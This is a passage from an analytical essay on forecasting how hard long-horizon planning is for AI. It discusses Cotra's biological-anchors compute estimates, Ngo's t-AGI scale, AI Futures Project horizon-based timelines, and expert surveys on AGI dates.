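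Longer delays would then hurt even an ideal planner, because it would see fewer results before the project ended. The researchers would therefore need a reference program, tuned to the simulator, that learns from the same records, and they would report each agent's earnings as a share of the program's. They would also test the model on each kind of decision separately, with the delays and prices already worked out. If it still chose wrongly, its failure in the full project would not be evidence about its ability to plan ahead.

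No one could help the agent during a run, and the scaffold, the stored notes and the computing budget would stay the same. With 200 runs at each delay, the standard error of a success rate would be at most 3.5 percentage points, small enough to tell a real drop from chance.

The remaining confound is that commercial models differ in how their developers trained them. To remove it, the researchers would train one open model themselves, using only published reinforcement learning methods and only nurseries with delays of five weeks or less. They would save copies after increasing amounts of training and test each copy at every delay. They would also have to list beforehand which methods count as known, or the two sides would argue afterwards about whether the winning method was new.

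Shah's conjecture would gain a lot of support if the copies became nearly perfect at five weeks but stayed at the short-sighted level at fifty. It would gain more if one addition, such as LeCun's separate levels of planning, then closed the gap with no extra computing power. If the results at fifty weeks improved along with those at five, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture, because the model would have learned to plan for delays ten times as long as any in its training.

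The result might also fall in between, with the fifty-week scores improving so slowly that each doubling of the delay takes several times as much training. In that case, building long-term planners would require no new idea in principle, but they might still arrive late because training them would cost too much.

A simulated nursery has no councillors who change their minds, so an agent that runs it well might still fail with a real field. A good result therefore seems weaker evidence than a bad one. If an agent couldn't look fifty weeks ahead even in a small world with fixed rules, it would be hard to believe that it could do so in a parish.

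## How forecasters judge the difficulty of the step

Until somebody runs an experiment like the nursery one, forecasters have to judge the difficulty of long-term planning from weaker evidence. They usually give their answer as a date, which is hard to interpret because it also depends on which milestone they mean and how fast they expect computing power to grow.

### The price of a longer training example

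Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, treated long-term planning as something developers could buy with enough computing power. Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much it would take to train transformative AI, which she pictured as a model that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Her formula multiplies three numbers:

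training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the number of calculations the model performs per second of thought, and *N* is the number of examples it learns from. *H*, the horizon length, is the number of seconds of thought that one example takes. For a model that learns to predict the next word, *H* is at most about a second, because each prediction can be checked within that time. If an example is a project that succeeds or fails after a year, *H* is a year of thinking at human speed, which a fast computer might get through in hours.

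Cotra based her estimate of *F*, about 10¹⁶, on the human brain. She guessed that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. A rule based on existing networks, *N* = 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8, then gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples.

| Horizon length | Calculations needed for training |
|---|---|
| One second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ |
| One hour | 2.3 × 10³⁴ |
| One year | 2.0 × 10³⁸ |

A year contains about 30 million seconds, so the last row is about 30 million times the first. If computing power for training grows fivefold every year, developers have to wait ln(31.6 million)/ln(5) years for the difference, or just under 11 years. Other growth rates give other delays:

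| Yearly growth | From one second to one hour | From one hour to one year | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 6.4 years | 7.1 years | 13.5 years |
| 5 times | 5.1 years | 5.6 years | 10.7 years |
| 10.7 times | 3.5 years | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

In this model, training an AI to plan a year ahead takes an extremely large amount of compute but no new idea. The compute rises in proportion to the horizon because the number of training examples depends only on the size of the AI. If the number of examples also had to grow with the length of the task, as in the simple estimate for a single reward at the end, compute would rise with the square of the horizon, and the delay at fivefold annual growth would be about 21 years.

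Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. Her main reason for taking long horizons seriously was learning rather than planning, because she expected a transformative model to need to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text and was still less useful than a person in almost every job. The human ability to learn probably evolved through selection over whole generations, so it might also take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

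She also listed ways around the problem. One was to train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a complicated decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. This would turn a long-horizon problem into a short-horizon one. It is similar to Dai's proposal, except that the combined system is used to train a single model instead of being the final product.

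Skills learned on short examples might also carry over to longer ones. To see how much this matters, Cotra considered ten time scales, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times as long as the one before. A share *q* of the examples goes to the shortest scale, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on. If *q* is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If *q* is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. The second average is about 150,000 times the first, which makes a difference of more than seven years at fivefold annual growth. Nobody knows how to measure *q* in advance.

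OpenAI's Dota system shows how a short horizon can be enough to win a match. Cotra estimated its horizon at only about two minutes, and thought its very strong fast tactics had made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. On her reading, the victory is weaker evidence that long-term planning is easy to train.

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, though she had seen little evidence that learning over long horizons had come to need less compute. The most important change was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough to transform the world. She thought models trained on short examples could probably do this, partly because so much code is available to learn from. Systems that learn new skills efficiently could come later, with those models' help. This is close to Drexler's picture of services that develop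 other services. It also means much of the ten-year change in her forecast came about because she no longer required the hard step, rather than because she had decided it was easy.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reviews the forecast and finds the main error in another part of the model. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200 per cent. With the increase in chips included, effective computing power grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she expected. A later version of the model, run with the corrected growth rates, gives a date of about 2030 for AGI.

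Alexander thinks the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because Cotra averaged over many possibilities and the extremes cancelled out. That is a fair comment on her average, but someone who was sure that only long horizons would work would have given a much later date. Her median estimates were 10³¹ calculations for short horizons and 10³⁸ for long ones. GPT-3 had used about 10²³, so the gap between the two estimates is nearly half the distance, in powers of ten, from GPT-3 to the higher one.

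He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years. He argues that if the average employee leaves an AI laboratory within a year, then a series of people who each work for less than a year can still do valuable work. This is a good argument for composition, though a person who takes over a project usually has colleagues who remember why it began.

### A scale instead of a threshold

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed measuring generality by the length of task a system can handle. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

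| Time the expert has | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| One second | Answering trivia, recognising objects |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| One hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, giving legal opinions |
| One day | Writing insightful essays, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
| One month | Founding a company, supervising large projects, making scientific discoveries |
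| One year | Basically everything |

With this scale, forecasters can disagree about how fast systems improve without first agreeing on which level counts as AGI. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. In 2019, he doubted that anyone could divide even the work of writing a blog post among services. The two views are compatible if joining parts is easy only when each part is very large. In that case, connecting services is a good way to get from one-year tasks to ten-year tasks, but not from one-hour tasks to one-year tasks.

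Most of Ngo's reasons for expecting slow progress up the scale are matters of degree. Staying coherent over time is hard even for people. The longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training, and longer training episodes take more computing power and more real time. He also says current designs may be bad at long tasks, but gives this little weight and expects fixes to turn up.

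One commenter argued that how long a task takes a person is the wrong thing to measure. He once spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would perform. By the end, he had formed a set of concepts that existed nowhere else, and could immediately see how a weaker laser would affect the rest of the design. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but he thought AI would soon be able to do that, whereas the lidar work would need new algorithms. Ngo replied that a really good summary would require the same kind of exploration. He accepted that his framework implies AI will become able to do different month-long tasks at closer to the same time than one would otherwise expect.

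If the commenter is right, the missing idea is about forming new concepts, and services would need it as much as agents would, as with continual learning.

Ngo also made several predictions for the end of 2025, each of which he thought more likely than not. He predicted that neural networks would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans for the real world, averaged over a wide range of fields, but that the best humans would still be better at sticking to a plan over several days. So he expected AI to become superhuman at making plans before it became superhuman at following them. He added that written plans are of limited use, since the best ones often involve trying something, seeing what happens and trying again.

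The second prediction seems to have held, since models still fell far short of a good strategy in Andon Labs' simulated vending business at the end of 2025. The first is hard to check because nobody has carried out plans made by people and by models in enough fields to compare them.

In the discussion, Ngo guessed very roughly that *t* would grow tenfold every eighteen months, which meant that systems would be able to work coherently for several days in six or seven years. Daniel Kokotajlo expected *t* to reach 100 seconds in 2025 and 2,000 seconds in 2026, and to have no limit by 2027. He thought that systems good at all half-hour tasks would need only a little more training to do much longer ones, and would also speed up AI research.

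Kokotajlo attributed his disagreement with Cotra, Shah and others to different estimates of how much computation it would have taken to train AGI with the methods of 2020. He thought about 10²⁹ calculations would have been enough, and believed they would say something like 10³⁶, because they expected systems to need a great deal of training on long tasks. He expected systems to learn most of what they needed from short tasks. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, which is about ten years of growth if the computation used in training increases fivefold a year. If Kokotajlo understood Shah correctly, Shah's intuition about long-term planning implies roughly this much extra computation.

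### How long a task an automated programmer must handle

Kokotajlo later helped found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that used METR's time horizons to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The forecasters first decide what time horizon such a system would have, then estimate when the trend will reach that horizon.

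In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required horizon at 80 per cent reliability from three years to one, citing how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

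Opus 4.6 had an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that horizon has to double 10.7 times to reach one working year and 12.3 times to reach three.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | October 2031 | March 2030 |
| One year | January 2031 | September 2029 |

Cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by six to nine months, while the faster doubling time brings it forward by sixteen to nineteen months. So the requirement, which is the more direct judgement about how much planning a programmer needs, has the smaller effect on the date.

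Even the earliest date in the table is more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median, because he expects the doublings to speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. After 27 months, in May 2028, the horizon reaches one year. It reaches three years only two months later, so under this assumption it hardly matters which of the two is required. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because that is the total time that infinitely many such doublings would take.

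Kokotajlo's case for faster doublings is the opposite of Shah's conjecture. He thinks a system that can do very long tasks has already learned most of what even longer tasks require. The trend up to 2026 can't show who is right, because they disagree mainly about tasks longer than any METR has tested.

The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that the method has "huge weaknesses". The forecasters say it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now give more weight to uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In a simplified version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

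This method doesn't require an estimate of how far ahead a programmer must plan, but the present uplift is also uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, a figure from a METR study, as something like a lower limit. With the other numbers unchanged, the method gives 13 months for an uplift of 4 and 44 months for 1.04.

The AI Futures Project's full model also makes little allowance for the possibility that present methods lack a necessary idea. In the model, the share of programming tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which the forecasters set to level off above 100 per cent. They explain that a curve levelling off at exactly 100 per cent would always leave some tasks that people do better, which they consider unrealistic. They may well be right in the long run, but if present methods could not do one kind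 of planning, the curve would stop short of 100 per cent until somebody found the missing idea, and the model does not include such a pause.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue, gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is only modest support for that date, because he chose the inputs to all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. They also say the new dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a delay caused by a pause for safety reasons wouldn't show that the dates were wrong.

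Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) requires AI to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability, because AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every 170 days, AI would reach that point four years after the forecast. A month is a twelfth of Kokotajlo's requirement, but the milestone is also easier, since a system can speed up research long before it replaces every programmer.

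A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. A forecaster writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had expected models to manage easily checked software tasks about four times as long as the METR tasks they can manage. He now thinks the factor is around twenty, and possibly well over a hundred. If horizons double every four months, a factor of twenty equals 17 months of progress, even though the model is the same. Requiring a one-year horizon therefore means little unless the forecaster also specifies how easy the work is to check.

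### Asking people for dates

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and, in a separate question, when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent probability in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

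The choice between the two dates makes a large difference in arguments about AGI. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites 2116 as evidence that experts are far more cautious than the heads of AI companies. Someone arguing that experts expect AGI fairly soon could cite 2047 from the same survey.

At first sight, the 69-year gap seems to show a strong belief among the researchers that combining services is the hard part. Perhaps they expected machines to order soil tests, book contractors and count flowers by 2047, but not to manage the field until 2116.

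But the literal wording doesn't support that reading. Managing the field is a task, so a machine that can do every task can manage the field. By the first date, machines would also be better than people at every research task, including working out how to combine tasks into jobs, so it is hard to see why working that out should take them another 69 years.

The wording probably explains much of the gap. The word "task" suggests something short and clearly defined, while "occupation" makes people think of nurses, judges and priests. Some may have considered whether society would accept a machine in the role, although AI Impacts told them to consider only what would be possible. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, so few had reason to notice the conflict. A better survey would ask the same person how many years would pass between machines being able to do each of a nurse's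 tasks and being able to do the whole job. An answer of several decades would then be a judgement about how hard it is to combine the tasks.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two questions about general AI with much more exact criteria. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, answer questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to, do well in the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. For the "first general" AI, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

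Users have generally put the second milestone several years after the first. The second milestone mainly adds robotics and a harder conversation to the criteria. Neither list includes a project that lasts for months, so the delay doesn't measure the difficulty of long-term planning. An AI system could meet all the criteria and still lose track of such a project.

Both questions touch on composition in another way, because their rules require a unified system and exclude one that developers have simply put together from subsystems specialised for each test. Drexler's services could therefore pass every test and still not count. A general language model that calls a few tools would probably count, though the boundary isn't very clear.

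The same commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2081. That figure comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT appeared, so it's a poor guide to what such people believe now. The tournament's question also depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. The median doesn't show whether the late date reflects doubts about planning, robotics or what would satisfy Bostrom.

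### Whether a trend can reveal a missing idea

None of these methods measures the chance that long-term planning needs a conceptual breakthrough. Cotra came closest to giving it a number. She gave 90 per cent of the weight to her estimates of the computing power needed, and left 10 per cent, a figure she chose by judgement, for the possibility that they were all far too low. That 10 per cent includes most of the chance that an idea is missing, along with every other reason the estimates might be too low.

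A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that any new ideas needed to continue it will arrive about as often as before, not that none will be needed. If training models to reason was a new idea, for example, METR's trend already includes its effect. The assumption is reasonable if progress depends on many small ideas, but much less so if it depends on a single hard one.

A trend also gives little warning of a barrier. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that present methods stop working somewhere between tasks of 30 hours and tasks of a working year, and that the barrier is equally likely to be in any of the roughly six doublings in that range. Steady progress up to 30 hours leaves the chance at 20 per cent, because we would expect that progress whether or not there is a barrier later. After three more doublings without trouble, we have ruled out half the places where the barrier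 could be, and the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11 per cent. Measuring that progress requires reliable tests about 240 hours long.

Forecasters have overestimated the difficulty of some past milestones, which gives some reason to distrust claims that a new idea is necessary. In an earlier survey with AI Impacts, in 2016, researchers expected machines to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could write passable ones by the end of 2022. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025.

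Forecasters have also expected faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project estimates that the world has moved at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very fast progress. Cotra said in 2022 that she had been right about one difficulty, having predicted that training models to learn complicated new skills efficiently would not become cheap in the near future.

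The milestones that AI reached earlier than forecasters expected were quick to check. A teacher can mark an essay in ten minutes, and mathematicians can check an Olympiad proof the same day. These successes are weaker evidence about how soon AI will succeed at projects whose results take years to check.
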